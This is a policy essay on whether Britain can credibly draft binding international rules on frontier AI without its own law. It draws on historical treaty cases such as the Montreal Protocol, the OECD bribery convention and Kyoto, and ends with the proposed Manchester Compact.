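Other governments can treat the delay as evidence about whether the British government is committed to binding frontier rules. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they start with a 50% belief that it is. A committed government fails to introduce a bill in a given period with probability 0.3, because even popular bills sometimes lose out to other business, while an uncommitted one fails with probability 0.8. After one period without a bill, they should lower their belief to about 27%.

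If no bill appears, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the government is committed:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 27%

If a bill had appeared, the same method would have raised the figure to about 78%. Observers therefore learn a good deal either way.

Now suppose that a powerful ally is threatening tariffs. A committed government might well back down, so its probability of failing to legislate rises to 0.7. The uncommitted government's probability rises to 0.9. After no bill, the calculation becomes:

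(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.35 / 0.80 ≈ 44%

This time observers barely change their minds, because almost any government under that much pressure would have failed to legislate. How far they change their minds depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so the reason for a delay matters as much as the delay.

Other governments can't be sure how much pressure there was, because the main evidence comes from a few anonymous Labour sources. If they thought the two situations equally likely, whichever kind of government Britain had, their belief would fall to about 37%.

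The excuse also weakens with time because American pressure explains the delay in early 2025 better than the one in late 2026. If observers accepted the excuse for one period without a bill and rejected it for the next, their belief would fall to 44% and then to about 23%. The second drop is probably too large, because the calculation treats the two periods as independent. An obstacle that blocked the bill once, such as the copyright dispute, could easily block it again, which would make the second failure weaker evidence.

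The bigger difficulty is that a government can sincerely want a treaty while putting off a domestic law. It might want binding rules only if other countries adopt them too, because it fears losing investment by going first. If observers thought Britain was in this position, they could infer little from the missing bill about what it wanted internationally.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has mainly argued that Britain needs no statute because AISI's expertise already gets it access to unreleased models. If he is right, foreign officials might ask why they need a binding treaty when they could build a good testing institute and ask companies for access. He could answer that few countries can match AISI, so most would need rules to get the same access. That is a decent answer, but Britain would then be recommending to other countries a kind of rule it considers unnecessary for itself.

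### Hypocrisy

Martha Finnemore, an American political scientist, reserves the word "hypocrisy" for actions that contradict "proclamations of moral value and virtue" (quoted in Millar, 2024, *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics*). By that definition, Peter Kyle was not a hypocrite when he missed his own deadline for the bill. Britain would come much closer to hypocrisy if it told other countries that responsible governments put legal duties on frontier developers, while putting none on Google DeepMind.

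It is less clear how much harm this would do. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that unrestrained hypocrisy undermines the legitimacy of a dominant state's power, but judicious hypocrisy can help such a state reconcile its ideals with its interests. She was writing about unipoles, states far more powerful than any other. In an essay excerpted in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013), she and Henry Farrell argue that American hypocrisy matters more than other countries' because most of the world lives within an order the United States built.

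So these arguments apply only partly to Britain. An inconsistent Britain would not threaten the world order, and other governments may not care much. But Britain has to rely on persuasion and can't fall back on its power, as a dominant state can, when people stop admiring its example.

Millar describes the charge of hypocrisy as a possible "weapon of the weak", because a government that has publicly endorsed a principle is easier to shame into following it. The charge also tends to affirm the principle. A government that attacked Britain for having no frontier law would be implying that countries ought to have one, which would be awkward for a government that opposes binding rules. Such a government might still make the charge to waste time. Millar worries that accusations of hypocrisy move attention from the merits of a principle to the consistency of the accused. Delegates negotiating rules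 on frontier AI could end up arguing about the King's Speech instead of how to test models.

The charge of a double standard would largely disappear if Britain proposed duties that applied equally to itself, because it would then be asking other countries to join it in doing something new. The charge would be much stronger if the duties fell mainly on others, or if Britain relied on flexible wording to avoid changing anything at home. The Framework Convention already contains flexible wording that lets states deal with private companies through voluntary measures.

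Climate diplomacy offers some evidence that other countries notice what a would-be leader does at home. *The UN climate change negotiations and the role of the United States* (Parker and Karlsson, 2018) draws on 3,661 questionnaires completed by participants at eight annual UN summits from 2008 to 2015. Respondents could name as many leaders as they liked, and 48% of national delegates named the United States in 2010. The figure fell to 37% in 2011 and 31% in 2012, after President Obama had failed to get a climate bill through Congress and progress on regulation had stalled. It was back at 48% by 2015, after he had used executive powers to cut emissions.

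The same survey shows that a country can be seen as a leader without a domestic law. The share of delegates who named the United States rose from 19% in 2008, under President Bush, to 47% in 2009. The main change was a new president who took an active part in the talks. The EU, which made leading by example central to its strategy, fell from 58% in 2008 to 36% in 2015. Parker and Karlsson (2017) also note that the EU's image of itself as a leader was less widely shared outside Europe.

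The American recovery after 2012 is hard to interpret, because domestic action and diplomacy increased at the same time. Participants were also naming leaders, not necessarily countries they trusted. The United States could lead partly because of its emissions and wealth, so a smaller country with the same legislative record might have done worse. The survey suggests that inaction at home can lower a country's standing somewhat, and that energetic diplomacy can make up for much of the loss.

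### Getting a promise through at home

A sincere government may still be unable to keep its word. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) treats international negotiation as a game played at two tables. Leaders bargain with foreign governments at one table and with their own legislatures, parties and interest groups at the other. A country's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements its domestic groups would accept. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

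Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, when a leader chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, when a leader wants to keep it but can't win approval for it at home. Fear of either can prevent a deal. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the other leaders worried more about whether President Carter could deliver on his energy promises than about whether he was sincere.

Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision needed to carry out an agreement. By that definition, Britain's main ratification hurdle would be passing the Act of Parliament needed to put duties on companies, not formally ratifying the treaty.

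Putnam points out that outsiders may find it hard to tell voluntary from involuntary defection, so negotiators can pretend that a choice was forced on them. Britain would find this difficult. An American president can plausibly blame the Senate, but a British prime minister with a majority can usually get a bill through, even if the Lords delay it. Ministers have never introduced a frontier AI bill, so they cannot blame Parliament for rejecting one. Foreign governments will therefore tend to attribute the lack of a law to ministers' choices.

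Ministers could reply that American pressure left them little choice. In the calculation above, that explanation raised belief in their commitment from 27% to 44%, but it also makes Britain look less able to keep its commitments. If Washington could stop a modest testing bill, it could presumably stop Britain from carrying out a more demanding treaty, particularly one that applied mostly to American companies.

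According to Putnam, negotiators gain credibility by having delivered on earlier agreements. Britain's failure to ratify the Framework Convention therefore weakens its credibility, although many other signatories have been just as slow. Andy Burnham can argue that he should not have to answer for Keir Starmer's delays. Putnam thought it an open question how far a country's reputation attaches to its individual negotiators. Burnham's argument would be stronger if he had not kept the same AI minister.

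A government that doubts it can meet a treaty's obligations may also draft a weaker treaty. Parker and Karlsson describe how American negotiators shaped the Paris climate agreement so that it would not need the Senate's approval, which was one reason the national emissions targets were not binding. Britain might similarly prefer clauses it could satisfy without a new law. Such a treaty could be easier for everyone to sign, but governments that wanted strict rules would have reason to suspect Britain of protecting itself.

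Putnam's account of Bonn also contains an argument in Britain's favour, because the international deal helped leaders pass policies they had struggled to pass at home. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, privately wanted to stimulate the economy and let foreign governments push him into it. Carter's promise at the summit was instrumental in his later decision to remove controls on oil prices. But Putnam thought the deal was possible only because a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Burnham's cabinet contains such a minority on frontier AI.

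### Clauses that nobody has tried

A government that has enforced a rule has usually found out what is wrong with it. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI had tested the model, so a competent drafter would now make any testing duty cover the final version of a model.

Britain learned about that problem without a law, and AISI probably knows more about testing in practice than most regulators do. But voluntary testing can't show what happens when a company refuses to hand over a model, disputes that it has crossed a threshold, or argues that British law doesn't apply to its Californian parent. Britain has not imposed a duty that companies could challenge or published a bill that their lawyers could criticise. A binding treaty would be most likely to fail on its clauses about access, thresholds and jurisdiction.

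Parker and Karlsson call leading by example "directional leadership", and part of its value is that the first mover can show a policy is feasible. If a delegate claims that no company would accept compulsory testing, it is easier to respond when companies already accept it somewhere. The EU can point to such companies, but so far Britain can point only to voluntary commitments.

This disadvantage is fairly small for now, because the European and Californian rules are so new that nobody has much experience of enforcing them. Britain could copy the best clauses from both and ask officials in Brussels and Sacramento how enforcement is going. Its disadvantage will grow as those officials deal with their first serious disputes.

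### Market power

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, uses the term "Brussels Effect" for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow around the world. It works best when companies can't afford to leave a large market and find it cheaper to meet one strict standard everywhere than to make a different product for each market. Regulators must also be able to enforce the rules. When this happens, a country gains less by rejecting the rules, because its companies already follow them to sell abroad.

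Britain has capable testers but a much smaller market than the EU. A British testing duty might have more reach than you'd expect from a market that size, since a company that tests a model for Britain has also tested it for everyone else. But companies can release a model later in Britain or not at all, as they already do with some models. If British rules were much stricter than other countries', British customers would most likely wait longer for new models.

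A domestic law would therefore have given Britain only a little more leverage in treaty talks. Britain could have more if it acted with the EU or the United States, but it would have to persuade them first.

### Leading without a law

Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, distinguishes three kinds of leadership in building international institutions. Structural leaders turn economic or other power into bargaining strength. Entrepreneurial leaders set the agenda, suggest solutions and broker compromises. Intellectual leaders supply the ideas that shape how others understand the problem. Leading by example is not one of the three. Young argues that much of the work of building institutions happens when different kinds of leadership interact.

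Britain has good claims to entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership. It got the American and Chinese governments to sign the Bletchley Declaration, and AISI can tell diplomats from first-hand testing what current models can do. Neither depended on a frontier law. If the United States or the EU supplied the structural power, Britain might not need much of its own.

A state without a law also has no national model to defend. EU negotiators will find it hard to accept a treaty that contradicts the AI Act, and other governments may suspect them of trying to export it. Britain could accept a threshold based on computing power, capability or a company's revenue without amending a domestic law. In Putnam's terms, it has a larger win-set, at least on these technical questions, which makes agreement easier.

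But Putnam warns that flexibility can also weaken a leader. Other negotiators can push around a leader who could get many different deals approved at home (a large "win-set"), whereas a leader with fewer options can refuse a concession by saying that the legislature would never accept it. If the United States wanted to delete compulsory testing from the text, the EU could answer that its own law already requires developers to evaluate their models. Britain has no such law to cite, so its flexibility as host would help countries that want a strong agreement less than those that want any agreement.

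The EU's experience in climate talks shows a similar trade-off. According to GLOBUS's policy brief *More commitment, wider recognition* (2020), the EU put less emphasis on leading by example and binding targets after the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009. It moved towards dialogue, shared leadership and more voluntary instruments. The brief considers this shift vital to securing the Paris Agreement, but warns that it may prevent effective solutions to climate change.

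*Environmental leaders and pioneers* (Wurzel and Liefferink, 2017) classifies states by their ambitions at home and abroad. Pushers have high ambitions in both, while symbolic leaders ask for more abroad than they do at home. Britain looks like a symbolic leader on binding frontier AI rules, though the label is a little unfair because AISI is a serious domestic effort. A symbolic leader can still be useful if it runs negotiations well.

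Defenders of Britain's bid can also say that governments should judge a draft on its text. A well-written clause on incident reporting works equally well whoever wrote it, and a state that ratifies a treaty is bound by what the treaty says. This argument is strong for a finished text but weaker during negotiations, when delegates have to guess why the drafter left a phrase vague or postponed a difficult question. Delegates who already doubt the drafter's motives will be more suspicious. The drafter also chooses the starting point, which can survive many rounds of amendment in a large negotiation.

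### Which doubts matter for which role?

The importance of each doubt depends on whether Britain is convening the talks, drafting the rules or accepting them itself.

| | Convening | Drafting | Being bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sincerity** | Minor: governments can attend without trusting the host's motives | Major: delegates will read vague clauses in the light of what they think Britain wants | Moderate: matters until Britain ratifies and legislates |
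| **Consistency** | Minor, unless the host presents itself as a model | Moderate: worst if the duties fall mainly on other countries | Moderate: accepting and applying the same duties would answer most of the charge |
| **Ability to deliver** | Minor: the host mainly has to run the meeting | Moderate: Britain may avoid clauses that it could not carry out | Major: other governments need to know that Britain will pass the necessary law |
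| **Tested text** | None | Major for enforcement clauses, minor for technical testing | Minor: Britain would find the problems later, when it applied the rules |
| **Leverage** | Minor: a host with little market power may seem less threatening | Moderate: Britain can't make refusal costly, and a law would not change that much | Minor for Britain's own acceptance, but important for getting others to accept |

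Britain's record as a convener therefore doesn't rule out serious weaknesses in the other two roles. These weaknesses matter more as an agreement becomes more binding. A government that signs a declaration gives up very little and can ignore Britain's later conduct. But one that accepts binding duties on its own companies does so partly because it expects other countries to do the same. If Britain then failed to pass its law, companies elsewhere would have legal duties that British developers did not.

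## Have states drafted binding rules before having their own?

States have drafted binding international rules before having equivalent rules at home. Switzerland did so on AI, and the United States did so for the main duty in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A domestic law still helped in some cases, more by giving companies at home a reason to want their foreign rivals bound too than by impressing other governments. The worst failures came after the drafting, when a government could not or would not do what it had agreed to.

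The table compares seven cases. CFCs are chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, that damage the ozone layer. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich democracies that negotiates economic standards.

| | Law at home when drafting began | Role in the talks | Result | Own later compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, ozone** | Ban on most CFC spray cans, but no limit on total production | Leading advocate of deep cuts | Binding Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Domestic rules in 1988, faster phase-out later |
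| **United States, foreign bribery** | Criminal ban since 1977 | Main advocate for two decades | Binding OECD convention, 1997 | Little enforcement before the treaty, a great deal after it |
| **Britain, climate** | Binding national targets from 2008, before the Paris talks | Active campaigner inside the EU | Paris Agreement, 2015, with non-binding national targets | Large emissions cuts, but inadequate plans |
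| **Switzerland, AI** | No general AI law | Chair of the negotiations | Binding Framework Convention, 2024, flexible on companies | Signed in 2025, not yet ratified |
| **Britain, finance** | Extensive law, lightly applied | Host and chair of the 2009 G20 summit | Non-binding commitments and a new standards body | Major reforms from 2010 to 2013 |
| **United States, Kyoto** | No binding limits on greenhouse gases | Major influence on the design | Binding Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Never ratified |
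| **Britain, foreign bribery** | Old corruption laws of doubtful reach | Participant | Binding OECD convention, 1997 | No adequate statute until the Bribery Act 2010 |

### Half a law on ozone

In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In March 1978 three American agencies banned the chemicals as propellants in spray cans, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency chronology, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

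Consumers and manufacturers had begun to abandon CFC aerosols before the US banned them. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and others followed. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) gives an estimate that DuPont, the world's largest producer, and other US manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the American ban.

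The ban did not at first make the United States better at drafting international rules. In the talks of early 1985, the United States and the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, were each in effect asking the other to adopt the law they already had. The United States belonged to the Toronto Group, with Canada and several Nordic countries, which offered governments a choice of four sets of measures, three of them mainly about spray cans. The EEC wanted a limit on production capacity, like the one it already had.

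The Europeans had found a real flaw in the American approach. Aerosol use had fallen by 51% since 1976, but other uses had grown by 36%, according to *Facing a Distant Threat*, from the UN's environment programme. The European Commission calculated in *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985) that if other uses kept growing by 3% a year, world production would triple before 2030 even with aerosol use frozen. But the Europeans' alternative was just as convenient for them. Their factories were running at about 65% of capacity, so production could have risen by half before it reached the proposed limit. In March 1985 governments settled for the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that required no specific cuts.

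By 1987 American negotiators were proposing an international freeze on the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, followed by a 20% cut and later a further 30% cut, although no American rule limited total production. Half the cabinet disagreed. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how the interior secretary and his allies reopened the scientific and economic arguments during the talks. The State Department warned that a reversal would mean an "embarrassing loss of international credibility". Ronald Reagan sided with the State Department in late June, less than three months before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September.

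According to the EPA, the Montreal Protocol committed the United States and 22 other signatories to halve their output of the main CFCs by 1998. The agency issued the American rules in August 1988, almost a year after the signing. The United States therefore drafted the treaty's most important duty before regulating at home. It could regulate quickly because Congress had already given the EPA power to control ozone-depleting chemicals, in 1977. British ministers have no comparable power over frontier AI developers.

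Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, argues that the protocol extended to other countries a level of protection that the United States already enforced. That is true of spray cans but not of the 50% cut. The earlier spray-can ban made the cut harder for Americans. The Pacific Northwest Laboratory, in work for the US energy department, pointed out that other countries might meet their first reductions just by restricting aerosols, which the United States had already done.

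### Who wanted the ozone treaty?

American leadership is one of several possible explanations. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, which alarmed the public far more than predictions of a gradual decline had. Reagan's economic advisers estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. The State Department expected American courts to order cuts if the talks failed, which would have hurt American companies while their foreign competitors carried on.

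Maxwell and Briscoe give more importance to DuPont. Ordinary CFCs had become a poor business, and the substitutes would probably sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not buy them while the old chemicals were available. DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) also finds that DuPont and its British competitor ICI helped shape governments' negotiating positions.

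None of these explanations is enough alone, and Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and commercial incentives all had to align. DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the 1970s but stopped funding research on them once regulation looked unlikely, so it needed pressure from scientists and governments. The aerosol ban mattered partly because American producers had learned what it cost to be regulated alone. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers a competitive advantage.

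Even the United States, which led the effort, did not always help. Days before the signing, American delegates proposed a rule that would have let any country with at least 10% of world CFC production hold up the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. American allies opposed it. Once the treaty was in place, however, the United States complied and then went further, deciding in 1992 to end CFC production by the end of 1995.

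In *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre calls the process "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". The scientific questions proved easier to settle than in many environmental disputes, the chemicals were specific, and their makers could profit from replacing them.

### Twenty years of lobbying on bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. It followed scandals in which American multinationals had paid foreign politicians, and it was the first law of its kind, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016). Other governments did not pass similar laws, and several European countries even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable profits.

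American companies complained that the law put them at a disadvantage against their competitors, according to Euromoney's *Anti-corruption law goes global*. They lobbied for years to weaken or repeal it. When that failed, the better option was to get their competitors bound by the same rules. In 1988 Congress asked the president to pursue an agreement through the OECD, and in December 1997 governments signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which came into force in February 1999.

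The American ban on bribery was not enough to persuade other countries, and the treaty took twenty years. For most of that time, foreign governments seem to have seen the ban as a commercial advantage for their own companies. That changed in the 1990s, partly because corruption scandals had discredited politicians in several European countries and partly because of pressure from American business and diplomats. The ban did serve as a model for the treaty's text. Much like American law, the treaty covers companies that pay bribes, not the officials who take them, and tolerates small payments to speed up routine paperwork.

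The United States had hardly enforced the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act when it wanted other countries to copy it. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, describes "enforcement silence and then an enforcement explosion". In 2010, companies paid a record $1.8 billion in penalties and surrendered profits. A likely reason for the increase is that other governments had promised to prosecute their own companies too, so American prosecutors could pursue American companies without simply handing those companies' contracts to foreign competitors.

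Brewster and Dryden's *Building Multilateral Anticorruption Enforcement* found that other countries investigated and prosecuted bribery far less vigorously than the United States. But in February 2025 Donald Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the 1977 act, and prosecutors resumed that June under narrower guidelines.

Both American cases suggest that a national law that imposes costs on powerful domestic companies can lead them to support a treaty. This would work poorly for Britain because most frontier developers are American. If they objected to a British law, they would be at least as likely to ask Washington to get it repealed as to ask for the same rules everywhere.

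### The Climate Change Act

Britain has itself tried leading by example. The Climate Change Act 2008 committed the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, with five-year limits along the way and an independent committee to advise on them. The Centre for Public Impact's *Green legislation* calls it the first national law with legally binding targets for reducing emissions. When ministers published the draft bill in 2007, they could already cite state-wide limits in California.

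The Act came long after international climate negotiations began, but before the talks that produced the Paris Agreement in 2015. *10 Years of UK Climate Change Act*, a presentation of research from the London School of Economics, credits it with raising Britain's international standing. The Foreign Office built a long campaign around the Act, and the researchers believe it helped Britain play a leading part at Paris and inspire other countries.

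They may be right, but the Act's effect is hard to isolate. Britain negotiated as a member of the EU, which had a large market and climate laws of its own. The Copenhagen summit failed only a year after the Act passed. The Paris Agreement also left out binding national emissions targets, the Act's central feature. The 2014 understanding on emissions between China and the United States probably did more to make a global deal possible than any British statute.

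The Act has had a clearer effect on Britain's own conduct. Emissions fell quickly, especially from power stations, and the government met its first three five-year limits. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero by 2050. *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, 2018) argued that the Act still needed reform if Britain was to meet its international obligations. The Grantham Research Institute, where the three worked, wanted a legal deadline for ministers to publish their carbon plans. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans did not meet the Act's requirements, and ministers had to write new ones.

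No court could do that with a summit declaration or a voluntary agreement. A later Parliament can still repeal the Act, and the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised in October 2025 to do so. Interviewees in *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) had already disagreed about how well the Act protected climate policy from political backsliding.

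### A Swiss chairman without a Swiss law

Switzerland is the most direct example of a state helping to draft AI rules for others while it had no general AI law of its own. The Council of Europe's AI committee elected Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official, as its chair at its first meeting in April 2022 (Council of Europe, *Inaugural Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*). The Swiss government approved a negotiating mandate that September, a few days before talks on the text began, according to a Swiss press release reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2022).

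The committee had until November 2023 to produce a binding treaty but took until March 2024, which was still quick for a negotiation among 46 member states and 11 observers. "We are a small country. To convince, we must have good arguments," Schneider told Swissinfo in *US stooge or neutral Swiss?*.

The article reports plenty of criticism of Schneider, but none of it concerns the lack of a Swiss AI law. Campaigners accused him of giving in to Washington. David Sommer of the Digital Society association suspected that negotiators had let governments exclude private companies from the treaty's duties in exchange for an American signature. Schneider replied that the member states decided the content and that the EU's 27 countries made up more than half the committee. A chairman from a country with strict duties for AI companies might have resisted the compromise harder, but he might also have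 lost American support.

Swissinfo reports that Britain joined the United States and Canada in opposing binding duties on private companies that develop or use AI commercially. British representatives declined to comment. If the report is right, Britain's last known position in a negotiation on binding AI rules was that the rules should not bind companies. The Conservatives were in government then, and Labour's manifesto later promised the opposite, but other delegations may well remember Britain's earlier position.

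Switzerland was slow to act on the treaty its own diplomat had brokered, and unlike Britain it did not sign on the opening day. On 12 February 2025 the government announced that it would ratify the treaty and amend Swiss law (Swiss Federal Council, *AI regulation*, 2025), and it signed on 27 March (Digital Policy Alert). Officials were to have a bill ready for public consultation by the end of 2026 (Swiss Federal Chancellery, *Regulation of AI*), but by October 2026 the consultation had slipped to spring 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026). The bill will cover transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government also plans voluntary measures.

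Switzerland drafted binding international rules before having its own, and it has still not legislated more than four years after Schneider became chair. But it has said it will ratify the treaty, explained which areas of law it will change and set a date for consultation, none of which Britain had done by late 2026.

The Swiss government will host the next international AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Members of parliament from all six groups have asked it to seek minimum international standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. The government was willing to accept their motions, as cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports, though the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, favours minimal regulation.

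### London, April 2009

Gordon Brown hosted the G20 in London on 2 April 2009, when British financial regulation was discredited. As chancellor for a decade, he had defended light regulation of the City. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, had suffered a bank run in September 2007, and in October 2008 the government had promised £37 billion of public money to prop up three large banks. Two weeks before the summit, Adair Turner, who chaired the financial regulator, published a review that rejected much of the regulator's earlier thinking.

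Brown still got an ambitious agreement. The leaders announced $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy, mostly through the International Monetary Fund. They promised to regulate every financial institution large enough to endanger the system, including big hedge funds for the first time, and set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate national regulators. In 2010 central bankers and supervisors agreed much stricter bank capital standards, known as Basel III. None of this was a treaty, and each country had to put the standards into its own law.

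Britain passed major reforms after the summit. A 2012 act abolished the old regulator and split its work between two new ones, and a 2013 act required large banks to separate their high-street business from riskier trading. But in January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the final part of the Basel rules to January 2027, partly because it was unclear when the United States would apply them.

Britain already had financial laws when Gordon Brown led on international financial rules in 2009, so the case is a weaker precedent for its AI plans than it first appears. Britain's rules had just failed, but its regulator could license banks, inspect them, demand their records and fine them. It had used those powers badly, which was embarrassing but much easier to fix than having no powers. Turner's review also gave Brown a credible answer to critics, since Britain had admitted what went wrong and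 was changing it.

The crisis probably explains most of the result. Governments across the G20 were rescuing banks with public money and could see that bank failures in one country spread to others within days. London was also one of the world's two main financial centres, so no agreement on bank regulation could have worked without Britain. The British government can't rely on a similar crisis in AI, and it doesn't supervise a comparable share of the industry.

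### Kyoto without the Senate

American negotiators helped design the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, the first treaty to set binding limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States had no such limits at home, but in 1990 Congress had created a market in permits for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. That experience helped the negotiators get emissions trading into the protocol despite European doubts. They also agreed to cut American emissions to an average of 7% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012.

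The US Senate had already made clear that it would not approve the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. American emissions stayed above their 1990 level throughout the period when they were meant to be 7% below it.

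The Kyoto Protocol narrowly survived without the United States. It needed ratification by countries responsible for at least 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and the United States accounted for 36%, so nearly every other large emitter had to join. The protocol did not take effect until February 2005, after Russia had ratified it. The EU had doubted emissions trading when the United States pushed for it, but opened its own carbon market that year.

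A domestic climate law in 1997 would have made the American signature on Kyoto more believable, but the lack of one was not the only cause of the failure to ratify. The Senate opposed Kyoto for much the same reasons that Congress had passed no such law, which were cost and competition from countries without emissions limits. Other governments could have inferred from either the Senate's opposition or the missing law that ratification was unlikely.

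### Britain's long wait for a Bribery Act

Britain signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997 and ratified it a year later without passing a new law. Ministers said the existing rules were good enough. These were mainly judge-made law and corruption statutes passed between 1889 and 1916, none of them written with foreign officials in mind. The OECD's working group on bribery, in which member governments review one another, was not convinced.

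In 2001 Parliament extended the old offences to bribes paid abroad. Ministers published a draft corruption bill in 2003 but dropped it after heavy criticism from a parliamentary committee. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office ended its investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia, after the government warned that continuing would damage national security. No British court convicted a company of foreign bribery until 2009.

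In an unusually severe report of October 2008, the working group said that Britain's failure to reform might oblige business partners and development banks to make extra checks on British companies. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, and it took effect in July 2011. The Act created a corporate offence of failing to prevent bribery, which lawyers often describe as stricter than American law.

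The OECD's pressure was one of several causes. The BAE affair had embarrassed the government at home, the Law Commission had drafted a replacement for the old statutes, and American prosecutors were pursuing British companies. In February 2010 BAE agreed to pay $400 million in the United States for false statements and export offences rather than bribery. But the OECD's regular reviews kept the subject under discussion through three prime ministers and gave domestic campaigners official findings to quote.

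Ministers made a similar argument about the Framework Convention in 2026. They could be right this time, because the AI treaty is much more flexible than the bribery convention. Foreign officials who remember the earlier case may still want to see the details.

### The limits of seven cases

Switzerland's case alone disproves the claim that a state can't draft a binding treaty without having its own law. The seven cases cannot show how much harder it is without one, because they are all well-known negotiations that ended in an agreement. Treaty proposals that nobody took seriously, from governments without a domestic law, probably left little for historians to study.

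The cases also overlap. Two concern the same bribery treaty, two concern climate change, and Britain or the United States is the main actor in six. Several are hard to classify. Montreal supports having a law first if judged by the aerosol ban, but counts against it if judged by total CFC production. If reclassifying one case changes the pattern, the pattern is weak evidence. Even a clear correlation would not prove that the law produced the treaty, because a government that cares more about a problem is more likely both to legislate and to negotiate well.

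Ozone is in some ways the natural comparison with frontier AI, because a few companies made the product and scientists predicted serious harm before anyone had observed it. But DuPont had substitutes it could sell at a higher price once governments restricted the original. Frontier developers have no equivalent safer product that a treaty would create a market for, although a company that had already paid for good safeguards might want its competitors to be made to do the same.

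Foreign bribery is probably a closer parallel to frontier AI. In both cases, a government that acts alone fears that its companies will lose business to countries with looser rules. Evidence of a breach is usually inside a company, often in another country, so other governments depend on the company's home government to look for it. The United States also has most of the leverage in both cases. The main differences make AI harder, because bribery is easier to define than a dangerous capability and the United States was pushing for the bribery treaty. Britain took more than thirteen years after signing that treaty to bring an adequate law into force. At that pace, if Britain signed an AI treaty at the end of 2027, it would have a matching law in 2041.

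## Can an international agreement come before the British law?

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants other countries to agree common principles on AI before Britain passes a law of its own. Nothing prevents this, and there is a decent case for it, because most frontier developers are abroad. But no British law requires developers to do most of what he wants, so Britain could sign his proposed agreement and still be unable to make a reluctant developer follow it. If ministers wait for the agreement before starting on a bill, they could also run out of time to pass one before the next general election.

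### The Manchester Compact

Burnham explained the plan on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, made up of MPs who chair other Commons committees. Controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and he wanted the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The G20 is made up of 19 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU and the African Union.

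Burnham said the compact would rest on four principles, according to the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The first was "control at every level", meaning that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Under the second, transparency, developers would tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents rapidly. Under the third, independent experts, perhaps embedded in the companies, would check how well developers managed the risks. He called the fourth "AI for good". According to Byrne's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he added that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors".

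At the start of December, the compact was still only this list. AISI was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain would take over the presidency from the United States.

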